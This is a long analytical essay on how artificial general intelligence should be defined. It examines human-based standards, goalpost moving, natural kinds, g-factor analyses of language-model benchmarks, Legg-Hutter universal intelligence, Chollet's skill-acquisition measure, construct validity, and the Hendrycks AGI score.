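One argument from usage seems to rule out many definitions. *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, an essay from an online forum, takes people as the standard examples of general intelligence. Many definitions require an AGI to do anything a human can do, which includes doing physics as well as Einstein, and almost nobody can do that. The essay concludes that such definitions present a genius-level standard as an ordinary human one and so make AGI seem further away than it is.

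The argument exposes a real ambiguity. Imagine a town of 100 adults, each with a different trade, who can all also read a letter and plan a trip. There are 102 tasks in total, and "anything a human can do" might mean:

- everything that at least one resident can do, which is all 102 tasks;
- everything that one particular resident can do, which is three tasks;
- everything that most residents can do, which is two tasks.

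Nobody in the town meets the first standard. Everyone meets the third, but a machine could meet it without being able to do anybody's job.

A definition could take into account that people can learn new trades. One commenter suggests comparing the machine with a median human who has had a month's training in each task. This is more demanding than the third standard and restores some of Voss's emphasis on learning.

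Defenders of the first standard reply that it was always about humanity as a whole. Another commenter on the essay says that most people can't do any of the interesting things humanity does, and that today's machines are not what people meant by AGI in the fifteen years before language models. Gubrud's definition and OpenAI's charter are good evidence that some people did mean humanity as a whole, because both cover far more kinds of work than any one person can do.

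Good evidence also supports the individual reading. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, a 2023 interview, Legg told Patel that by AGI he meant a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people can typically do. Temple University's *Artificial General Intelligence*, a page about the research field, traces the idea to "general intelligence" in psychology, or the *g* factor, which psychologists infer from the positive correlations among people's scores on different mental tests. They measure *g* in ordinary people as well as geniuses, so a definition on which only a genius has general intelligence is far from that source.

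The argument from excluded humans therefore works against anyone who claims to say what general intelligence is, but not against someone who uses "AGI" as a label for a technological milestone. White wine is yellow, but the name isn't a mistake, and "artificial general intelligence" can likewise name something that its separate words don't exactly describe. The label can still mislead people, so anyone who sets the bar at humanity's combined abilities should say so if they call it "human-level".

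In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) ask whether humans are general at all. If they aren't, the argument's first premise is false. Chen and his colleagues set this view aside as too far from how most people discuss AI, which is a fair reply because they are trying to follow usage.

Legg now uses two terms, "minimal AGI" and "full AGI", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, while full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. He expects full AGI to arrive three to six years after minimal AGI. Using two terms avoids having to decide which group had the better claim to "AGI".

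### Moving the goalposts

In 2023 Legg wrote that AGI wasn't far off, and that some people now wanted to set the bar so high that most humans wouldn't pass. Marcus, in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, replied that Legg had himself lowered the bar. About 18 months earlier Marcus had proposed defining AGI as an intelligence that is "flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". He says that he and Legg didn't disagree about the term at the time.

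Marcus's wording doesn't settle the matter, because it doesn't specify which humans. It mentions flexibility, resourcefulness and reliability, whereas Legg's 2023 wording requires only better than typical human performance on virtually all the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Morris and colleagues treat typical human tasks as the standard Legg and Goertzel used when they popularised the term, but Legg is a co-author of their paper, so Marcus needn't accept it as neutral evidence.

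Marcus also argues that nobody would buy a calculator that was merely better than the average human, so no AGI should get long multiplication wrong. This is a good reason to want a reliable machine, but it isn't evidence about what the word meant, since people who get long multiplication wrong are still intelligent.

The complaint that sceptics keep raising the standard for intelligence is much older. Around 1970 the computer scientist Larry Tesler remarked that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet, and people now call the habit of discounting each success the "AI effect". Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* makes the same complaint about reactions to recent systems. If Tesler's remark were used as a definition, no machine could ever be intelligent, but that would follow from the definition alone and not from anything we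 had learned about machines.

Sometimes, though, people are right to discount a success. After Deep Blue, they stopped treating chess as a test of general ability, but they didn't change what they meant by general ability. Newell and colleagues had warned decades earlier that a machine might win at chess by some trick, so the doubt wasn't invented to explain away Deep Blue's win. MIRI's essay acknowledges that its author might have taken a driverless car as a sign of AGI in the 1960s, because driving means acting alone, at speed, in an unpredictable world, and he hadn't imagined that Google would map the roads first.

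An evasive revision changes the property being defined. Suppose Priya says that general intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems in many fields, and offers a set of puzzles as a test. A model solves them all. If she then finds the puzzles in its training data, she can fairly throw out the result, because the problems were familiar to the model. If she instead announces that real intelligence needs a body, she has changed the property without finding anything wrong with the puzzles.

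A reader can tell the two apart by checking what the person said the property was before the result came in, and whether there is evidence beyond the test result that the machine lacks it. Rejecting the Turing test looks legitimate by this standard. As Quattrociocchi and colleagues point out, the chatbot Eugene Goostman reportedly passed a version of it by exploiting superficial cues and gullible judges. But the test's flaws don't show that today's models lack general intelligence, so the paper's argument still depends on its other evidence.

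The same check applies to people who lower the bar. Mitchell describes how physical skills were dropped from the definition of AGI, a change that looks suspicious because it came after robots had proved disappointing. The change was evasive if someone had promised a machine that could make coffee, though fair for people who had only ever cared about thinking. Dropping Gubrud's requirement that a system rival the brain in complexity is easier to justify. Morris and colleagues argue that today's models perform well without learning as humans do, which is a reason to think that brain-like processes were never necessary for the abilities Gubrud wanted.

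Legg had a theoretical reason for his own change of emphasis. His early measure of intelligence gives more weight to simpler environments, but an environment's simplicity depends on the choice of "reference machine", which the theory leaves open. He told Patel that he came to see human intelligence in a human-like environment as the natural reference point. This problem predates large language models, so it wasn't invented to let one qualify as AGI.

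People may also change the property openly, as long as they stop relying on their claims about the old one. If Priya decides that bodies matter after all, she can say so and admit that the model met her earlier definition.

These disputes are easier to judge when people commit to criteria in advance. Legg proposes a broad set of tests, after which teams with full access to the system would spend months searching for a typical human cognitive task that it fails. In 2022, Marcus offered Elon Musk a bet with five criteria, two of which ordinary people could not meet without training. When he answered Huang in September 2026, he cited the ten-item list he had drawn up with Brundage, so readers can compare the two lists to check whether his standard has changed.

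## Must a definition pick out a real property?

A definition of AGI would be fruitful, as the zoologists' definition of "fish" was, if knowing that a system meets it helped people predict facts about the system that they hadn't used to classify it.

### Gold, jade and white things

In 1843 the philosopher John Stuart Mill pointed out that white things need have nothing in common except their colour. Snow, chalk and a wedding dress are all white but share little else. Samples of phosphorus are different, because chemists keep finding more properties that they all share. Philosophers now call classes like phosphorus and gold natural kinds. A jeweller who identifies a lump as gold by its density can also predict that it will melt at 1,064 °C and won't rust, because every gold atom has 79 protons, which explains gold's other properties.

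A natural kind can lack a sharp boundary. The philosopher Richard Boyd argued that a species is a cluster of properties that some mechanism tends to keep together. A robin that has lost a wing is still a robin, and a birdwatcher can still predict its song. General intelligence could be such a kind if memory, planning and learning tend to occur together because the same mechanism supports them, even though some intelligent systems are bad at one of the three.

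The term "AGI" could also turn out to be like "jade," which refers to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that look alike but have different chemical compositions. A geologist who knows how jadeite forms can't assume that nephrite forms the same way. If "AGI" covers both machines that learn quickly and machines supplied with ready-made skills, discoveries about the first kind may not apply to the second.

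### What a boundary is for

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that people are free to define words as they like but can still draw a category's boundary in the wrong place, because a good category compresses information. Zack Davis, a writer on the forum LessWrong, developed the argument in *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* (2019).

Suppose 100 programs each take ten pass-or-fail tests, with half passing them all and half failing them all. If we label the programs that pass "general" and the rest "not general", those 100 labels are enough to reconstruct all 1,000 results. On a similar eleventh test, each program will probably get the same result as before.

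Suppose instead that the results are as random as coin tosses, and we label a program "general" if it passes at least six tests. This definition is just as exact, but the label saves no space, because we still have to record each result separately. It also doesn't help us predict the result of the eleventh test, because a "general" program has the same 50 per cent chance of passing as any other program.

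The blogger Scott Alexander took the opposing side in *The Categories Were Made for Man, Not Man for the Categories* (2014). He imagines a biologist telling King Solomon that whales aren't fish. Solomon rejects the correction because his language has one word for both, and it suits a kingdom where the same officials deal with everything people catch from boats. Learning all about the whale's lungs would give him no reason to change the word.

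Davis can accept most of this. Solomon's purpose determines which properties matter to him, but the facts then determine which grouping best predicts those properties. If he wants to know which hunters will need boats, grouping whales with fish works better than grouping them with cattle.

Alexander's argument has more force where prediction isn't the purpose. A country needs a voting age that officials can apply, and it can choose 18 without believing that 18-year-olds share some hidden property that 17-year-olds lack. A definition of AGI in a contract might work the same way, and its failure to pick out a natural kind would be no objection. But anyone who wants to infer from "Astra is an AGI" how well Astra will do at an unfamiliar job relies on a real connection between abilities.

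### One factor behind the scores

Psychologists have a method for finding such connections. It goes back to Charles Spearman, who proposed the *g* factor in 1904 to explain the correlations among people's test scores. In most sets of tests, one factor accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in scores.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied the method to language models, treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a mental test. He collected published scores for 39 models, released between February 2019 and December 2025, on 14 benchmarks. Only 42 per cent of the cells in his table have a number in them, because laboratories stop reporting old benchmarks and early models never took the new ones. For his main analysis he used the 19 models that had scores on all five of these:

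- MMLU, which covers general knowledge;
- GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems;
- MATH, which comes from mathematics competitions;
- HumanEval, a coding test;
- GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

Krakauer used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted total of scores that captures as much as possible of the difference between models. If three models scored 20, 50 and 80 in maths and 30, 60 and 90 in coding, a single number for each model would capture all of the difference. In Krakauer's data, this total, called the first component, captured 90 per cent, far more than is usual for people.

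Release date explains part of this. In a school with pupils aged from 5 to 15, shoe size goes with vocabulary because older pupils have bigger feet and know more words. Newer language models are likewise better at nearly everything. Krakauer therefore estimated how each benchmark score rises with release date and analysed only how far each model was above or below the trend. The first component still captured 77 per cent of the variance, and all ten correlations between benchmarks remained positive. He also reports Ilić and Gignac's earlier study of 591 models, in which a general factor accounted for about 66 per cent.

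The "fall" in his title is less certain. The first component captured 92 per cent among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77 per cent among seven from the next six months. Krakauer attributes the drop to laboratories specialising in different ways, but seven models are very few. A later figure of 64 per cent comes from only four models, tested on a shorter list of four benchmarks. He concedes that four models are too few to test for a second factor, and no second factor passed the test in the larger groups.

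Krakauer also argues that models trade some skills off against others. When he removed the general factor, seven of the ten correlations between the leftover scores became negative, and the average was −0.24. Arithmetic alone would produce roughly this result. If a pupil subtracts her average mark from each of her five marks, the differences must add up to zero, so some will be negative whenever others are positive. Krakauer's five tests have almost equal weights, so if their leftover scores vary by similar amounts, the average correlation has to be close to −1/(5 − 1) = −0.25, even if those scores are pure noise. The correlations between particular pairs may still be meaningful, since competition maths and difficult science stayed positively correlated, as did arithmetic and coding.

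Fairly good evidence shows that a language model's score on one academic benchmark helps to predict its score on another. The cause is less clear. Spearman thought that *g* was something like mental energy. His critic Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that test scores would correlate even without a single cause, as long as each test drew on an overlapping sample of many small abilities. Language models' scores can also correlate because developers train the models on much the same text and tune them for the same well-known benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac concluded that the models' scores show achievement rather than intelligence.

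A general factor also describes the differences within a group, not how capable any member is. Suppose some pocket calculators differ only in how many of their keys have worn out. Their scores in addition, multiplication and division would correlate strongly, but no calculator would be generally intelligent. Conversely, if every model got full marks on every test, there would be no differences to analyse and the factor would vanish. Krakauer thinks a claim that a model is approaching AGI should be a claim about the correlations between benchmarks, but under most definitions in circulation it is a claim about what that model can do, which the correlations don't establish.

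### "No such thing as general intelligence"

Some researchers think there is no such property to find. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". She argues that different problems need different abilities, and that these can conflict. For example, young children's minds change rapidly, which lets them learn quickly and flexibly but also makes them poor long-term planners. She expects machines to have similar limits.

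In the same article, the cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan doubts that intelligence tests measure anything so basic. Today's teenagers pass calculus exams that almost no one could have passed a few centuries ago. He concludes that societies have accumulated knowledge and now teach children to compute rather than to grow food, not that teenagers are more intelligent than their ancestors.

Gopnik's example shows that one mind can't be best at everything at once, which leaves open whether a mind can be broadly capable. People don't usually object to the word "general" in a general practitioner's title, because she will see a patient with almost any complaint, even though she doesn't do brain surgery. Trade-offs are also compatible with Spearman's correlations, because a runner who trains for marathons may lose some sprinting speed and still beat most people at both distances. Lupyan's point is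 a bigger problem for anyone who treats a test score as a direct measure of a fixed property, because schooling can raise the score.

LeCun's version of the denial is more mathematical. In a 2019 interview with Lex Fridman, he said that the optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each fibre could only be on or off, there would be 2^1,000,000 possible images, and 2^(2^1,000,000) ways of sorting those images into two groups. A brain could learn only a tiny fraction of them. He added that if someone rearranged the fibres at random, the person would never see properly again, because the brain depends on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the scene. LeCun concludes that human intelligence is highly specialised, and that we think it is general because we can't imagine most of the problems we can't solve.

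Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He seems right about how the word "general" is used. Hardly anyone who calls people generally intelligent means that they could learn every possible way of sorting images. Nearly all of these ways follow no pattern, as if somebody had tossed a coin for each image, and nobody needs to learn them.

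The same reply works against an argument from the "no free lunch" theorems, which state that no method does better than any other when you average over all possible problems. For example, if every possible sequence of 0s and 1s is equally likely, then after 0, 1, 0, 1 the next digit is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, and no method of guessing does better than chance. But Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, points out that the theorems assume that a problem and its opposite are equally probable, which isn't plausible for real-world problems. A bus that came at ten past eight from Monday to Thursday will usually come at about the same time on Friday. A method that looks for regularities can therefore be better in general, although Hernández-Orallo allows that the advantage seems very small for some kinds of optimisation.

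Unless generality means doing equally well on all conceivable problems, a definition has to weight some problems more than others. Legg and Hutter's definition is the most ambitious attempt to do this without mentioning people.

### Every environment, weighted by simplicity

Legg and Hutter worked from informal definitions that all describe an individual succeeding at something in surroundings it doesn't fully know. In their model, an agent chooses actions, and an environment sends back observations and a reward. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if it is right. It should always guess one head, unless experience suggests that the coins are biased.

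The universal intelligence Υ of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ.

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. An environment whose shortest program is one bit longer gets half the weight.

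Legg and Hutter defend each part of their definition. They use rewards because an agent may not understand language, and people already train dogs this way. They include every computable environment because they want the widest range that a computer could in principle test. They allow random events because a program can calculate the odds of a coin toss without predicting how it will land. They cannot give all environments equal weight because there are infinitely many.

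Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation of the evidence is the best. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of k, and then 58. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, so they reward people for preferring simple patterns. Legg and Hutter want their measure to reward this preference on average, even though the simple guess will sometimes be wrong.

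No program can calculate K for every environment, so the measure isn't a practical test. A more serious problem for the definition is that the length of the shortest program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter specify the language by choosing a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. A task that takes a program of a few bits on that machine may need a long program on another.

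For many purposes the choice of machine hardly matters, because changing it changes the complexity of anything by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two machines. But a few bits make a large difference to the weights. For example, there might be two agents, Ada and Bo, and only two environments, a maze and a card game.

| | Maze | Card game |
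|---|---|---|
| Ada's expected reward | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Bo's expected reward | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Program length on machine 1 | 2 bits | 4 bits |
| Program length on machine 2 | 4 bits | 2 bits |

On machine 1 the maze has a weight of 2⁻² = 1/4 and the card game 2⁻⁴ = 1/16. Ada scores 0.9/4 + 0.3/16 ≈ 0.24, and Bo scores 0.4/4 + 0.8/16 = 0.15. On machine 2 the weights are swapped, so Ada scores 0.9/16 + 0.3/4 ≈ 0.13 and Bo scores 0.4/16 + 0.8/4 ≈ 0.23. Bo is now the more intelligent, although neither agent has changed.

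This can happen even to the agent that is supposed to be the most intelligent possible. Hutter had designed AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score, provided that the measure uses the same reference machine as AIXI does. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that on another machine AIXI can score close to zero. The proof is short:

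1. Find out which action AIXI takes first.
2. Describe an environment in which that action leads to "hell", with no reward ever again, and any other first action leads to "heaven", with the maximum reward forever.
3. Choose a machine that gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the total weight.

Under one choice of universal Turing machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001 on Legg-Hutter intelligence, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter also proved that for any computable agent, including one that does nothing, some choice of machine gives it almost the highest possible score. They call the measure "entirely subjective".

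The theorems don't show that sensible reference machines would give conflicting rankings of a person and a thermostat, because they use machines built to produce these results, which the paper itself describes as unnatural. But nobody has said which machines are natural. One idea was to prefer machines that others can imitate with a short program, but the obvious ways of making this precise either have no solution or require a reference machine to begin with. Legg later used human-like environments, which avoids the problem by giving up the aim of a measure that doesn't depend on people.

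*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises a further doubt about fruitfulness. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. The paper also gives a reason to doubt that anyone will prove interesting general truths about the measure. Such a truth would either depend on the particular choices in Legg and Hutter's definition, which seems unlikely, or hold whatever the choices were, in which case it would probably be weak. If that is correct, then once someone has picked a machine, universal intelligence is exact, as temperature is, but it has no counterpart to the gas laws.

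### Does relativity make AGI undefined?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, draws the much broader conclusion that strong claims about AGI are "not false but undefined" unless they specify a set of tasks and how much each one counts. He says he has proved this, and has also proved that no AGI could verify that it is an AGI.

He first defines AGI as a relation between an agent, a family of tasks, a probability distribution over those tasks, a measure of performance, and a budget of time, memory and other resources. The agent must satisfy nine axioms. Five concern breadth, learning within a task, transfer from earlier tasks, combining tasks and coping with small changes. The other four require the agent to pursue goals independently, benefit from tools, judge its own chances accurately and obey constraints.

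His first theorem is that the same agent can be an AGI under one distribution and not under another. To prove it, he takes an agent that is better at one task than at another, and puts all the probability first on the task it does better and then on the other. The theorem is correct, but it follows almost immediately from his definition, which already makes AGI relative to a distribution. It can't show that someone who defines AGI differently has failed to define it.

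Some of the other theorems prove less than Majumdar claims for them:

- He says that "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution can stop an agent from being an AGI. His proof needs a change larger than the failure rate that the definition allows. If the limit is 5 per cent and a system fails 1 per cent of tasks, someone has to move more than 4 per cent of the weight to tasks it fails. A tiny change is enough only for a system that is already at the limit, as with any pass mark.
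- He says that no agent can be an AGI under every distribution. What he proves is that an agent's lowest possible average equals its score on its worst task. An agent that scores 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 on the only three tasks will have an average of at least 0.8 however anyone weights them, so it passes any threshold up to 0.8.
- He says that an agent isn't robust if a permitted change makes it noticeably worse at any set of tasks with a probability above zero. But his own axiom tolerates some failures, and the last step of the proof works only if the tolerance is zero.

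Majumdar's argument about self-verification uses Rice's theorem, which states that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property (apart from trivial properties that all programs have or all lack). The theorem depends on some programs running forever. Majumdar's agents have to stay within a fixed budget, so if the list of tasks is finite, an examiner could run an agent on each one until the budget ran out. A version of the result might hold for an infinite list, but he would have to prove it separately.

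Even a valid version of the argument would rule out only a checker that is right about every agent. Engineers prove that particular programs work correctly, although no program can do this for every program. The argument therefore doesn't show that an AI system can't safely judge whether its successor is an improvement, or that schemes for self-improvement are, in his word, "ill-posed". He also calls forecasts of AGI category errors if they don't specify the tasks. Vague forecasts deserve this criticism, but Metaculus lists the tests a system must pass.

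Anyone who calls a system general should say over which tasks and with what resources. This makes generality relative, but a relative property can still be real. Sugar dissolves in water but not in petrol, so "soluble" is incomplete until a chemist names the liquid. Once she has named it, she can predict whether the next spoonful will dissolve.

### Skill that money can buy

Chollet accepts that intelligence is relative to a range of tasks, and he chooses the human range openly. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* he defines a system's intelligence as its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks, taking account of three things:

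- its priors, meaning the relevant knowledge that it had before it started;
- its experience, meaning how much practice or data it has had;
- generalisation difficulty, meaning how far the situations in the test differ from those it has practised on.

His full formula is long, but for each task it is roughly

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience),

and he averages this over the scope. Suppose that three programs reach the same standard at a new card game, and that the difficulty is the same for all of them. The first has 10 units of relevant knowledge at the start and needs 10 units of practice. The second also starts with 10 units but needs 190 of practice. Programmers have given the third 200 units of strategy, so it needs no practice. By this measure the first is ten times as intelligent as either of the others, because 1/20 is ten times 1/200.

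He divides by priors and experience because, he argues, developers with enough training data or hand-written rules can get a system to almost any standard at a particular task, even if it can do nothing else. A high score may therefore reflect the developers' resources more than the machine's own abilities. Xu (2024) argues similarly in *What is Meant by AGI?* that a system that can adapt to an open environment can learn a wide range of tasks, whereas a system that solves many problems may never have learned anything, because its programmers specified what it should do.

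Xu also accepts that a typical machine-learning system shows intelligence during training but none during testing, because by then it has stopped learning. It would be strange to say the same of a student taking an exam. Chollet's definition avoids this consequence because efficiency at learning is a lasting disposition, which a system can have even when it isn't learning.

The definition plausibly picks out a real property because it supports predictions about how a program will handle new tasks. If a program has quickly learned twenty very different games, it will probably learn the next one quickly. If its developers instead prepared it for each of the twenty games separately, its record is little guide to how it will do at a game they haven't prepared it for. Such predictions also matter to an employer whose work changes from month to month.

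An employer whose work stays the same has less reason to care how efficiently a system learns. A hospital that needs a program to read one kind of scan wants the most accurate program, however many scans it took to train. Priors and experience are also hard to quantify. Chollet defines them in terms of program length, so his measure depends on the choice of reference machine, and nobody can say exactly how much relevant knowledge a model has absorbed from most of the internet. His ARC puzzles approximate the definition with problems meant to be unfamiliar and to need only basic knowledge.

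Whether efficiency at learning is one property or several is also an open question. A system could learn games quickly and languages slowly, and an average over both would then be as uninformative as the label "general" for programs that pass tests at random. Krakauer's benchmarks can't settle this, because they measure how much skill each model had, not how quickly the model acquired it. Researchers would have to give many systems a varied set of new tasks, record how much practice each system needed on each task, and check whether the systems that learned one task quickly also learned the others quickly.

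## Does making a definition measurable make it better?

Many authors recommend their definition of AGI because people can measure whether a system meets it. A measurable definition lets forecasters tell when a prediction has come true, lets people who distrust each other run the same test, and keeps a company from declaring success without producing a number. But the AGI Society wrote in September 2026 that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted. Exact tests are easy to invent, but they may not measure the right thing. If someone defined a great novel as one with more than 400 pages, critics would agree on which books qualified, even though length doesn't make a novel great.

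### Turing's replacement

Alan Turing opened his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" He soon dropped it because answering it from the ordinary meanings of the words would amount to taking an opinion poll, which he thought absurd. He asked instead how well a machine could do in a game. In the version now called the Turing test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Turing expected that in about 50 years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of getting it right after five minutes.

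Success in Turing's imitation game is sufficient for thinking but not necessary, so the game doesn't define thinking. A thinking machine might fail because it did long sums too quickly and accurately to pass as human. Turing replied that this needn't worry anyone if a machine could play the game well.

Hernández-Orallo thinks that Turing meant the imitation game as a philosophical device for answering objections to machine intelligence, and that people have mistaken it for a practical test ever since. In the thought experiment, readers consider whether they would still refuse to say "thinking" if no amount of questioning could expose the machine. A real contest needs a time limit, judges and a pass mark, and a programmer can exploit all of them. According to Hernández-Orallo, a much-publicised contest in 2014 produced results not significantly different from those of earlier ones, or even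 from what was possible with ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turned people's statements back into questions.

### When the test becomes the meaning

Turing offered his game as a substitute for the question of whether machines can think. Bridgman's operationalism goes further and makes the measuring procedure the whole meaning of the term. He had good reason, because Einstein had shown that two events can be simultaneous for one observer and not for another. Bridgman thought physicists had overlooked this because they had never asked how anyone would check whether distant events happen at the same time. The psychologist Edwin Boring had similarly written in 1923 that intelligence is what the tests test.

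If someone stipulates that an AGI is whatever scores 100 per cent on a certain set of exams, nobody can object that the exams fail to measure AGI. But suppose an employee leaks the answers and a company trains its model on them. If the model then scores 100 per cent, it is an AGI by this definition, and the leak counts as a breakthrough in AI research. A strict operationalist also can't say that a new set of exams measures AGI better, because on that view a new procedure defines a new property.

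Physicists distinguish a quantity from an instrument's reading of it. A mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer that agree at the freezing and boiling points of water can disagree slightly in between. A physicist will ask which is closer to the true temperature, and that question makes sense only if neither reading defines temperature.

The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl gave the most influential answer to operationalism in 1955, in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. It concerned properties such as anxiety, which no single procedure defines. A theory of anxiety predicts that people will be more anxious just before surgery than a month after it, and that anxious people will sleep badly. If scores on a questionnaire follow this pattern, that is evidence that it measures anxiety. If they don't, the questionnaire, the theory or how the study was run may be at fault.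 Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is supposed to, and researchers have to build up evidence for it by testing many such predictions.

This explains what is wrong with the leaked exam. Its questions and pass mark are as exact as before, but a high score no longer predicts how the model will do on questions it hasn't seen.

### A score out of 100

The psychometric profile in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to make AGI measurable. Its standard is the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. To turn this standard into a score, the paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities and then into many narrow ones. Psychologists developed the theory from more than a century of studies of which test scores tend to rise and fall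 together.

Hendrycks and colleagues give three reasons for starting with a theory of human abilities. First, people are the only existing example of general intelligence. Second, the theory has more evidence behind it than its rivals, and almost all major clinical intelligence tests now follow it. Third, testing narrow abilities one by one makes it harder for a system to use a strength in one area to make up for a weakness in another.

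They chose ten domains and gave each a maximum of ten points, in order to reward breadth.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain the aims of the Congress of Vienna | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that fits several constraints | 0 | 7 |
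| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the plot of a film from last weekend | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a passage quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

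The table is more useful than an argument about whether GPT-5 is "nearly" an AGI. It shows that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 most in reasoning, mathematics and hearing, and that neither model could store new memories. In October 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100 was unlikely within a year. In August 2026 their website for the definition still gave scores only for these two models, though anyone may grade a newer one.

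The definition describes tasks and gives examples, and graders are supposed to test models on them with the best methods available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to train a model on the answers, but it also makes the score less exact. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may arrive at different totals, so the score of 57 depends partly on the grader's judgement, as an essay mark does.

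The weights are also questionable. Planning is worth one point, the same as drawing circles quickly with a mouse or saying "hello" promptly when told to. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that other weights would be reasonable.

A well-educated adult might not score 100. The sample questions ask for the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and three points depend on producing images and short videos. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100 represents somebody who has mastered everything on the list, not somebody with a college degree. A machine that exactly matched a typical graduate would then meet the verbal definition of AGI but score too low to count as AGI.

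### Do the tests measure the same thing in machines?

Doctors can learn something about an elderly patient's health from her grip strength. A vice has a much stronger grip but isn't healthy. The test works for patients because muscle strength in people correlates with other aspects of health.

Some mental tests work similarly. A short vocabulary test is a surprisingly good guide to a person's general ability, probably because people learn most words by working out their meaning from context, but an electronic dictionary would get full marks without working anything out. The evidence for the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory is likewise about how people differ from one another. It doesn't show that machines differ in the same ten abilities, or that a high score has the same causes in people and machines.

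Tests for people also tend to leave out abilities that nearly everyone has, because testing them wouldn't distinguish one person from another. For example, there is no need for an intelligence test to check whether someone will remember the examiner the next day. Hendrycks and colleagues sensibly give a lot of weight to remembering things from one day to the next and to not making up facts, since language models have had trouble with both. But the more they adapt the tests to machines, the less they can rely on a century of research on people.

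They also describe how a model can work around a weakness. A model that can't store memories may keep an entire project in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, and a model that misremembers facts may look them up. They call these tactics "capability contortions" and warn that the workarounds can give an illusion of generality.

A defender of the score could reply that machines don't have to succeed in the human way. If the definition is about what a system can do, a model that passes the memory tests with the help of a huge context window has passed them. This reply is consistent, but it weakens the case for using a theory of human abilities. Psychologists can rely on a few short tests because a person's scores on them predict how she will do on many others. If machine scores don't predict much beyond the tests, a score of 100 shows only that a system can do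 the tasks on the list, and somebody will have to separately check the rest of what an educated adult can do.

Researchers can investigate this using Cronbach and Meehl's method. For example, GPT-5 scored seven out of ten for on-the-spot reasoning, which covers problems that old habits won't solve. We would therefore expect GPT-5, or a later OpenAI model, to do fairly well on unfamiliar puzzles. But according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 0.4 per cent on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. The seven out of ten may have been too generous, or the games may also require the kind of memory on which GPT-5 scored zero. OpenAI attributed the low score to the way the test was run.

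### How a zero became 16

Even people who accept all ten domain scores still have to combine them. Hendrycks and colleagues add them up, but warn that a system with 90 points and no long-term memory storage would have a form of amnesia that the total doesn't reveal. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, therefore proposes a stricter aggregation rule. He uses a family of averages

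M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p),

where the s's are the scores and a lower value of p penalises uneven scores more heavily. At p = 1 this is the ordinary arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, in which you multiply the n scores together and take the nth root. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean. For two scores of 90 and 10, the three averages are 50, 30 and 18.

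Fourati's own measure is the average of M_p over all values of p from −1 to 1. He reports these results, in per cent:

| | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Average over the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 16 | 0 | 24 |

His 58 is one point higher than the sum of the domain scores above, which makes little difference. The 16 is a bigger problem, because GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, and a geometric mean is zero when any score is zero.

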